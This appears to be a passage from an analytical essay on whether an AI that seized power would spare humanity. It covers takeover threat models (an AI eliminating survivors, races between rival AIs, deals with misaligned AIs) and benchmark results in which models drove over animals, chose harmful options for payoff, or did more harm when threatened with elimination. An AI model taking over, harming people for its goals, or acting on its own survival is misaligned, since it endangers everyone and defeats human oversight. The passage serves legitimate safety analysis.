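An AI that had defeated humanity might still fear that survivors would build a rival superintelligence. In 2023 Soares argued that it would have no reason to leave clever enemies alive, since taking people apart for materials would be easier than watching them all closely enough to detect and stop such an attempt.

A participant in the same discussion replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person. A thousand 100-watt guards for each of eight billion people would need only about two trillionths of the Sun's output. The guards would not need to invent anything, because the AI would already have the same machines throughout its own society. The reply is convincing for an AI that controls the solar system. People would survive, though close surveillance would restrict their lives.

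The argument that an AI would need few resources to spare humans is less convincing for the first weeks after a victory. An AI with a few factories and a limited supply of computers would have to divert guards from its fight to stay in control. An AI willing to give up at most a billionth of its resources would also accept living people only if they added less than about one in a billion to its chance of losing everything. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the risk that low with few resources, but an AI that had only just won could not be so confident.

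### A race between two AIs

Christiano thought in 2023 that conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. AIs as a group would lose almost nothing by waiting a few days to spare humans, but a single AI that fell a few days behind might lose a large share of the resources to its rivals.

Suppose AIs A and B have equal industries that double in size every fifteen days, and they will eventually divide the reachable universe in proportion to their industry. Each would give up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive. If A pauses for a month to shelter people and B doesn't, B's industry will be four times as large as A's by the end of the month, and A's share of the universe will fall from 50% to 20%. People survive only if both AIs pause.

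| | B waits a month | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A waits a month | A gets 50 percent, B gets 50 percent, people live | A gets 20 percent, B gets 80 percent, people die |
| A carries on | A gets 80 percent, B gets 20 percent, people die | A gets 50 percent, B gets 50 percent, people die |

Whatever B does, A gets 30 points more by carrying on, and the same is true for B. Their slight care for people is far too weak to change this, so both carry on and everyone dies. The AIs end up with the same even split they could have had by waiting together. Waiting together would have taken only 15 trillionths of each AI's share. But if B waits, A has to give up 30 of a possible 80 points to wait too. That is 37.5 percent of its resources, or 25 billion times the fraction that waiting together would have taken.

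Slower growth does not solve the problem. If industry doubled once a year, a month's lead would produce a split of about 51.4 to 48.6. An AI that waited would still give up 2.8 percent of what it could have had, nearly two billion times what it would lose if its rival waited too.

Both AIs would gain from agreeing on how to divide the stars, however fast each one expanded. Neither could then gain by hurrying, and the loss from sparing people would fall back to 15 trillionths. Monitoring each other's factories would not be enough, because an AI that cheated for one day would keep a one-day lead, worth more than a percentage point of the universe in the example. The AIs would want such an agreement anyway, to avoid a wasteful war, so people might benefit even though both AIs cared about them only slightly.

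The AIs would have to make the agreement early. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, points out that some deals benefit everyone only while nobody knows how the future will turn out. An AI might accept half the stars if it could not tell whether it would win a race. It would have less reason to accept once it knew it was a month ahead, unless its rival could still threaten to destroy much of what they were dividing.

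Under the opium agreement of 1907, India and China cut back together, a modest example of matched restraint. By contrast, when Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, most of its rivals carried on, and Britain's share of the world's sugar production shrank. Britain could accept that loss because no rival could conquer it by growing more sugar, but an AI that waited while its rivals did not might lose everything.

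The agreement would also have to bind every AI capable of making Earth uninhabitable. Greenblatt says the expansion would happen even if only some AIs wanted it, unless the others made a deal with them or fought them. Caring AIs might therefore have to restrain their own side, as the United States did half-heartedly in the Black Hills and Charles V failed to do in Peru. A billionth of an AI's resources might not be enough for a war against a rival of similar strength.

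Soares and Christiano disagreed about how likely such a race would be. Soares did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. Christiano expected a more gradual transition, which would leave more time for a race. The argument that humans would survive because sparing them takes few resources is therefore least vulnerable to this objection in the kind of takeover Soares expects, although he thinks everyone would die for other reasons.

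### The price of impatience

An AI with no rivals might still refuse to wait. Suppose it values things 5 percent less for each year it has to wait for them. It would then lose about 0.4 percent of all it values by postponing everything for a month, nearly 300 million times what a patient AI would lose. An AI willing to give up a millionth of its resources for people would wait a month only if its yearly discount rate were below about 0.0012 percent.

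Greenblatt thought that an AI willing to give up more than a thousandth of its resources would probably overcome obstacles like these. By the same calculation, an AI willing to give up exactly a thousandth would accept a month's delay only if its discount rate were below 1.2 percent a year. A thousandth would not be enough in either version of the race. His assumption holds if the AI is mildly impatient, but a very impatient AI would have to care much more about humans to spare them.

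The AI could shorten the delay. Greenblatt suggests it could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, and pause only while it moved people into them. It could also do more of its early building on the Moon or Mercury. But an AI with a 5 percent discount rate would lose more than a ten-thousandth of what it values from even a one-day pause. Earth's resources would also matter more to it than to a patient AI, because they are the nearest.

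Impatience would also make a takeover less attractive. If an AI discounted the future at 5 percent a year, it would value something a thousand years away at less than a billionth of a billionth of the same thing today, so distant galaxies would be worth almost nothing to it. It would want things soon, and people might be able to provide some of them. Greenblatt therefore expects impatient AIs to be less eager to take over and more willing to accept a deal.

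Redwood Research describes how a deal might work with a misaligned AI that is still too weak to take over. People would donate money to a foundation that would pursue the AI's interests, and in return the AI would stop sabotaging safety work or reveal that it was misaligned. Most of the money would stay invested until people could check that the AI had kept its word, which would suit a patient AI better than an impatient one. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests quick, irreversible payments, which would appeal to AIs with short-term wishes and not require them to trust people for long.

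The same essay warns that an AI company might not have the authority to promise an AI what it wants. If AI improves very quickly, people may also go in a short time from a model they can control without paying it to one that would refuse even $100 billion. Redwood Research adds that a powerful AI whose wants grow with its resources would ignore the offer and try to take over.

Deals of this kind could prevent a takeover, but they would not make an impatient AI more willing to wait after one. If an impatient AI took over anyway, people would have offered it too little, or it would have broken the bargain. People would then depend on an AI that considered a month's delay a large loss.

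### Which stages of a takeover the argument covers

The argument that an AI would spare humans because it would give up little by doing so applies once the AI is safe from people and rivals and is willing to wait. It could also apply to a group of AIs if an agreement bound all of them. Before that point, sparing people could mean giving up a billion times as much, and an AI that cared slightly about them would have almost as much reason to kill them as one that didn't care at all.

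Sparing humans would require the most sacrifice from an AI in the early stages of a takeover, so slight care can protect only the people who survive those stages. If the takeover went smoothly, the sacrifice would shrink with time. The opposite happened in the Black Hills, where restraint required little sacrifice when the US government made its promise and much more six years later.

An AI with a narrow lead would have the strongest reasons to kill people, because they could still defeat it and rivals could still overtake it. If people could not prevent a takeover, they would be safer with an AI too strong for them to threaten.

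## Whether slight care leads to action when the cost is tiny

A patient AI that had already won and had no rivals would lose about 15 trillionths of its resources by waiting a month for people to reach shelter. An AI willing to give up a billionth for humans would wait. But an AI could care slightly about humans without being willing to give up any particular share of its resources, or it could be willing and never act. The history of empires gives limited help with either possibility, because restraint always required empires to give up a larger share.

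### Prices no empire faced

The cost of restraint varied widely in the historical cases. Relief at the Bihar rate would have taken about 30 percent of a year's Indian revenue in 1876, while the Sioux award took less than 0.02 percent of federal spending in 1980. Most of the refusals came when restraint would have cost several percent or more. A cost of one billionth is 50 million times smaller than a cost of 5 percent.

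A ruler who considers a duty won't be less willing to fulfil it because it costs less, but a duty can become so small that nobody considers it. The United States government collected about $32 million in 1832. A billionth of that was about three cents, when posting a letter cost at least six. Archives can't show whether the government honoured three-cent duties, because recording one would have cost more than fulfilling it.

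The nearest evidence comes from duties that cost a government a few hundredths of 1 percent of its income, which is still hundreds of thousands of times more than a billionth.

### A value for each person or a share of the budget

An AI might place a small fixed value on each human life, or it might set aside a small share of whatever it owns for humans. The difference hardly matters if the AI has modest resources, but if it expects to own the stars, the difference determines whether people live.

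One reader of Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research, who put the chance of slight care at no more than 10 to 15 percent, described what such care might look like. In the reader's example, the AI counts one human death as a loss of 1 and a star it can use for itself as a gain of 1,000. The death of everyone alive would then be a loss of 8 billion, far more than the AI would gain from the solar system, so the reader concluded that the AI would slow its expansion to keep people alive.

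Slight care may not lead an AI to save people even when doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. Suppose the AI can reach 10²⁰ stars and values each one 1,000 times as much as a person. If saving everyone alive delayed it by nearly seven months, it would lose one ten-billionth of those stars. That is 10 billion stars, which it values 1,250 times as much as everyone alive. Even a one-month delay would lose it stars worth nearly 190 times as much to it as all the people. An AI that instead set aside a billionth of its resources for humans would accept either delay.

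| | Values each person at 1 and each star at 1,000 | Sets aside a billionth for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Most it would give up to save everyone | 8 million stars | 100 billion stars |
| What saving everyone takes | 10 billion stars | 10 billion stars |
| Result | Everyone dies | Everyone lives |

The AI in the reader's example values one star at 1,000 and humanity at 8 billion, so it would gladly leave people the Sun. But it would kill them to avoid a seven-month delay, because the longest delay it would accept to save them is just under four hours. If it had only 10¹⁶ stars in reach, the seven-month delay would lose it a million stars, worth 1 billion in total, and it would save everyone.

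Another reader put the objection to Greenblatt in general terms, calling it a fallacy to assume that someone who cares slightly about something will spend a small percentage of their resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. On this view, an AI's small motives would not affect what it did unless it had some extra feature, such as a taste for variety.

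Greenblatt answered that he would call the taste for apples a slight preference. By slight caring he meant being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, even after discovering that one is extremely rich. He accepted that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not keep humans, since that goal gives no preference to whoever was there first. But he thought that even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, or kill aliens for their planet when leaving them alone would mean giving up so little.

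The reader agreed that people often behave like this but doubted that a superintelligence would. People are known to be insensitive to scale. In a survey from the early 1990s, economists asked Americans how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. On average, they answered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The reader argued that a mind with this insensitivity would be bad at many other things, so training would remove it.

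That argument conflates counting with valuing. An AI could count stars perfectly and still value the billionth star less than the first without making a mistake, just as people who understand money value their millionth dollar less than their first. Neither Greenblatt nor the reader had direct evidence on whether training would produce such an AI.

### Why diminishing returns matter

If every star is worth the same to an AI, the more stars it has, the more value it loses by giving up a fixed share of them. In the reader's example, giving up a share c of N stars loses 1,000 × c × N, which grows with N, while the value of eight billion people stays the same.

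Suppose instead that the AI values N stars at k × ln N, where k is a constant and ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of its stars then adds the same amount of value. Giving up a small share c loses

k × ln N − k × ln(N(1 − c)) ≈ k × c

and N drops out. If the AI values humanity at H, it will give up any share smaller than about H ÷ k to save it, however rich it becomes. A fixed value on human life has turned into a share of the budget.

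If the value an AI can get from resources has a ceiling, the value it loses through restraint shrinks towards nothing as it grows richer, and almost any concern for people outweighs that loss. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to have such a ceiling by valuing w dollars at 1 − e^(−αw), where α sets how quickly they approach it. With α at 0.01, an AI prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. It would also prefer a 51 percent chance of about $394 to a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe.

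The proposal is meant to prevent takeovers by making small payments more attractive than a risky rebellion. It would work only while an AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to rebel successfully, and Forethought accepts that an extremely powerful AI might be too sure of winning. Because of diminishing returns, such an AI would lose almost nothing by waiting for people to reach shelter after a takeover, so even slight care could be enough to make it wait. But it would also have little left to gain and everything to lose. If it thought survivors made its overthrow even slightly more likely, avoiding that risk would matter far more to it than gaining another galaxy, and it would still have a reason to kill them.

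Care can also be a share without diminishing returns. An AI might object to killing those who already exist, whatever it could build in their place. Greenblatt had this kind of motive in mind when he mentioned aliens. In the later discussion he gave about a 35 percent chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend more than one ten-billionth of its resources on keeping humans alive. He gave a 75 percent chance that trade would be a sufficient reason, provided the AI took acausal trade seriously and nobody offered it more for some other outcome. His confidence that people would survive the expansion therefore rests more on trade than on the AI's own kindness.

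### Priorities too small to act on

Even an AI with the right kind of care might not act on it. Greenblatt wrote that people and organisations "basically never do a good job" of carrying out tiny priorities that take few resources and are unlike their other work. Somebody has to remember the task, find out what it requires and interrupt something more important. For a very small duty, this can take far more effort than the duty itself.

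The effort of saving humans would be trivial for an AI that controlled the solar system. A million planners, each as able as a person and running on 100 watts, would use less than a billionth of a billionth of the Sun's output. The AI would also be reorganising all the matter on Earth, so it could hardly overlook eight billion people. Greenblatt thought it plausible but unlikely that an AI would know it cared slightly about humans and still never get round to saving them.

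Neglect is more likely than the Sun's output alone would lead us to expect, because people would need help early. They would need shelters before the oceans boiled, when the AI might have only a few factories and too few computers for its most urgent work. It would have to plan for a minor aim when it had the least computing power to spare.

The reader who raised the objection about peaches and apples noted that a model might preserve Earth if that took one quick decision, but fail if it took a long plan, because at each step it could switch to something it wanted more. If an AI had a 99 percent chance of sticking to the plan at each of 500 steps, it would finish less than 1 percent of the time. A capable AI would probably protect its plans against such lapses, as people do with contracts and reminders, but it would have to think this plan worth protecting.

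Humans might also have to share whatever the AI gives away. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that an AI might want to give a similar fraction of its resources to a vast number of other things. If it divided a billionth of its resources equally among all its minor causes, 67 causes would be enough to push humanity's share below the 15 trillionths that a month's delay would take.

### The Indian Vaccination Act

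In 1832 smallpox was spreading among the peoples of the Great Plains. Missionaries and Indian agents asked for help, and in May Congress passed an act to vaccinate the tribes. It gave the War Department $12,000, about one dollar in every 2,650 the federal government collected that year. By February 1833 doctors had vaccinated more than 17,000 people for at most about 70 cents each.

Lewis Cass, the Secretary of War, wrote that the government would in no circumstances send a surgeon up the Missouri River beyond the Mandan, and probably not beyond the Arikara, who lived lower down. The programme's doctors did not reach the Mandan. In the summer of 1837 a fur company's steamboat carried smallpox up the river. The Mandan had numbered perhaps 1,600 to 2,000, and fewer than 150 survived.

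Vaccinating 2,000 Mandan at 70 cents each would have cost $1,400, or about 0.004 percent of a year's federal revenue. Even if the distance had made the work ten times as expensive, it would have cost less than 0.05 percent. Congress had already accepted the principle and the government could easily have paid, so cost does not explain why it left the Mandan out.

Neglect may not explain the exclusion of the upper Missouri either. The historian J. Diane Pearson argues that Cass favoured peoples whose cooperation the government wanted for trade, treaties or removal to the west. If she is right, he considered the people of the upper Missouri and decided that they did not matter enough. Congress's scruple applied to Indians in general, but an official with other aims chose which of them would benefit.

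The Act supports Christiano's view more than the death of the Mandan might suggest. A government that was then driving tribes from their land still paid to protect thousands of people from smallpox, though vaccination also made it easier to move them. Somebody had asked the government to take on this small duty, and it had a budget and a department to carry it out. After a takeover, an AI's care for humans might have nobody to press for it, but a single AI would also have no official like Cass to obstruct it, unless one of its own aims had the same effect.

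### Flinders Island

By the late 1820s British settlers in Tasmania, then called Van Diemen's Land, were at war with the Aboriginal people. In 1830 Sir George Murray, the colonial secretary, warned the governor, George Arthur, that a policy aimed at their extinction would leave "an indelible stain" on the British government. That year Arthur spent about £30,000, roughly half the colony's yearly budget, to send a line of more than 2,000 soldiers, settlers and convicts across the settled districts, and they captured two people.

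Persuasion cost much less. George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher, travelled through the island with Aboriginal companions and convinced most of the survivors to leave it. The government settled about 200 of them on Flinders Island, off the north-east coast, where it promised to protect them from the settlers. It gave them food, clothing, houses, a doctor and Christian teaching. Most died there, many from pneumonia, influenza and tuberculosis. Forty-seven people were left to move back to the main island when the government closed the settlement in 1847.

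In 1846 eight of the people on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their country freely under an agreement, and complaining about the commandant. By then the settlers had the land and the war was over, so no one in power had an urgent reason to ask why the deaths continued. Aboriginal Tasmanians survived, many of them descended from women who had lived with seal hunters on other islands.

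Officials did not plan these deaths. They visited, wrote reports and paid staff, but doctors in the 1830s had no cure for tuberculosis. A superintelligence would not be limited in that way, so the death rate is weak evidence about AI. The change in what officials had to do is more relevant. Vaccination protected someone after a single visit, whereas exile left people dependent on officials for every meal for as long as they lived there. An AI that moved people into shelters would also have to keep providing for them, so its slight care would have to last as long as the shelters did.

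### Pricing an animal's life

Experiments on language models can vary how much a moral choice sacrifices while keeping everything else the same, which historians cannot do. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) put nine models in charge of tractors harvesting corn. When an animal stood in the way, the game paused and the model had to choose whether to drive over it or use extra fuel to swerve. The animals were in much the same position as humans would be during an AI's industrial expansion.

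Swerving usually took two units of fuel, about 1 percent of the 208-unit full tank in the published example. No tractor ran out of fuel. The models avoided nearly all the rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls. Each model played 30 games in which it was told that the crew's score would include whether it behaved as a moral agent, and 30 in which the instructions did not mention morality. In neither case was it told that its treatment of animals would count.

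| Model | Animals driven over, morality mentioned | Animals driven over, morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4 percent | 100 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9 percent | 84.6 percent |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4 percent | 100 percent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5 percent | 98.4 percent |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4 percent | 91.0 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7 percent | 100 percent |
| Mistral Small | 88.8 percent | 92.2 percent |
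| GPT-4o mini | 98.8 percent | 98.8 percent |

Claude Sonnet 5 ran over 17.8 percent of the animals when the instructions mentioned morality. Its other run was not comparable because the model's reasoning was effectively switched off.

Brazilek and colleagues then varied how much fuel swerving used, from one unit to eight (about 0.5 to 4 percent of a tank). Claude Sonnet 5 responded most clearly, killing 17 percent of the animals when swerving used one unit and 38.7 percent when it used eight. GPT-5.6 Terra also killed more as fuel use rose but still spared about 95 percent, and GPT-5 mini did not change noticeably. Across the whole range, four of the six models tested became significantly more likely to kill.

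Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate rose roughly in a straight line, by about three percentage points for each extra unit of fuel the detour used. If the line continued below one unit, the model would still drive over about 14 percent of the animals when the detour used a billionth of a tank. The game allows a check on that kind of extrapolation, because in about 22 percent of encounters the detour used no extra fuel. Some models still drove over animals in those encounters. Their records mostly show indifference, with no sign that they wanted to do harm.

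The amount of fuel needed to spare an animal therefore mattered less than whether the instructions mentioned morality. An eightfold change in that amount shifted the result by about 22 percentage points for the most sensitive model, whereas leaving out the moral criterion shifted it by more than 80 points for five of the eight models in the table. In one game without the criterion, DeepSeek V3.1 considered whether it was supposed to avoid animals, found no penalty in its instructions and drove over a pig. Avoiding the pig would have used about a hundredth of a tank of fuel, and the model never emptied its tank.

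### Larger prices and threats to survival

Other experiments offered models much larger gains from doing harm. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) has 2,440 scenarios in which a model managing a business must choose between meeting its target and avoiding harm. The harmful choice brought a benefit of 10 or 50 percent and affected 5 or 15 percent of the people involved. In a control set, the only harm was to cheap objects such as furniture.

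Claude Sonnet 4 avoided harming people 96 percent of the time, GPT-5 about 88 percent, GPT-4o 44 percent and the smallest Qwen model 7 percent. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Qwen models did more harm when the benefit was 50 percent than when it was 10 percent. The size of the benefit barely affected GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. But Claude Sonnet 4 also protected the furniture in 87 percent of the control scenarios, so much of its restraint looks like a general aversion to damage. An AI with that aversion might spare people without having any special concern for them.

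Simhi and colleagues added one instruction, telling the models to achieve their goal because nothing else mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of avoiding harm then fell from 56 percent to below 1 percent, and GPT-5's fell by about ten points.

In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested nine models in repeated games where each player gains by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. In one version, two AI companies decide whether to train on data that violates users' privacy. They split the market evenly if both respect privacy, but a company that cheats alone gets 75 percent. If its rival respects privacy, a company that does the same therefore gives up a third of the profit it could have made. Across all the moral settings, the models acted morally between 7.9 and 76.3 percent of the time. Every model cooperated more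 often in these settings than in the same games without a moral setting.

Threatening a model's place in the game also increased harm. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose internet memes to post for approval from other users. Under normal conditions, the models chose harmful memes, such as those with slurs or invented claims about public figures, between 26 and 79 percent of the time. When the rules said that a model would be eliminated if it earned too little, the rate rose in all ten, by an average of 15 percentage points. The models switched at once instead of waiting until they were losing.

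The models seem to have pursued whatever goal the task gave them, whoever stood to benefit, rather than giving up their scruples to save themselves. When Sakib and colleagues asked three models to advise a client, the models recommended harmful memes about nine points more often than they chose them when playing for themselves. The simulation also rewarded harmful memes most in about 70 percent of cases, which the models did not know but apparently expected.

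### Knowing that an act is harmful

In several of these experiments the models recognised the harm they did. When Simhi and colleagues asked models to rate the options, the models judged the harmful ones much as people did. In the meme experiment, the models called 88 percent of 92 memes harmful when judging them on their own, but mentioned harm or risk for only 53 percent of them when choosing under threat of elimination. The UK AI Security Institute reported a similar gap in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026). It found that a model often went ahead with acts that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people.

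*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) came closest to testing whether a model acts on a stated preference when it gives up nothing by acting on it. Seven models chose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, many described as numbers of lives saved, and each model's choices showed a consistent ranking. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports and translations. The instructions said that a sponsor would pay for one of the outcomes if the work won a competition. That outcome was sometimes near the top of the model's ranking and sometimes near the bottom.

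Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could do better work, because urging them to try hard produced the preferred version 77 percent of the time. But they did not write better essays even when lives they said they valued were at stake. The test is weaker if the models did not believe in the sponsor, which is possible, though they did produce worse work when the sponsor's cause was harmful.

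This is a more direct warning about slight care than the killing of animals is, because the models faced no competing goal and had nothing to give up. But the experiment compared outcomes the models liked more with outcomes they liked less. It did not test whether they would refrain from causing a death, which is the kind of choice involved in sparing humanity.

### How much this says about far stronger AIs

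The sacrifices in these experiments are close in size to those the empires faced. A detour that takes 1 percent of a tank is much more like a government giving up a few percent of its revenue than an AI giving up a billionth of the stars. Only the free detours and the writing tasks tested sacrifices near zero, and in both, some models still did nothing. These tests don't show how common this would be in an AI with its own long-term goals and time to think about them.

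In the tractor game, reasoning led to fewer animal deaths when the instructions mentioned morality. Claude Haiku 4.5 drove over 4.5 percent of the animals with reasoning on and 94 percent with it off. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, killed 0.6 percent however much it reasoned. This fits Greenblatt's expectation that capable AIs would be less likely than organisations to neglect small priorities. But reasoning made little difference without the moral instruction, so it seems to have helped the models act on a concern that somebody else had raised.

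Capability alone did not predict restraint. The two GPT-5.6 models spared almost every animal and the two weakest models spared very few, but several models in between did not fall in order of capability. In the meme experiment, some of the largest increases in harm came from the most capable systems. These results do not yet form a trend that we can extend to superintelligence.

The models' dependence on instructions is the hardest result to apply to an AI after a takeover, when no human would be writing the instructions. Adding four lines about how to drive the tractor, none of which mentioned animals, raised Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate from 3 to 18 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 4 to 39 percent. If a stronger AI still depended on such cues, how it treated people could depend on how it happened to describe the task to itself. If it had settled goals of its own, these experiments would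 be little evidence about them, because today's models mostly adopt the goals they are given.
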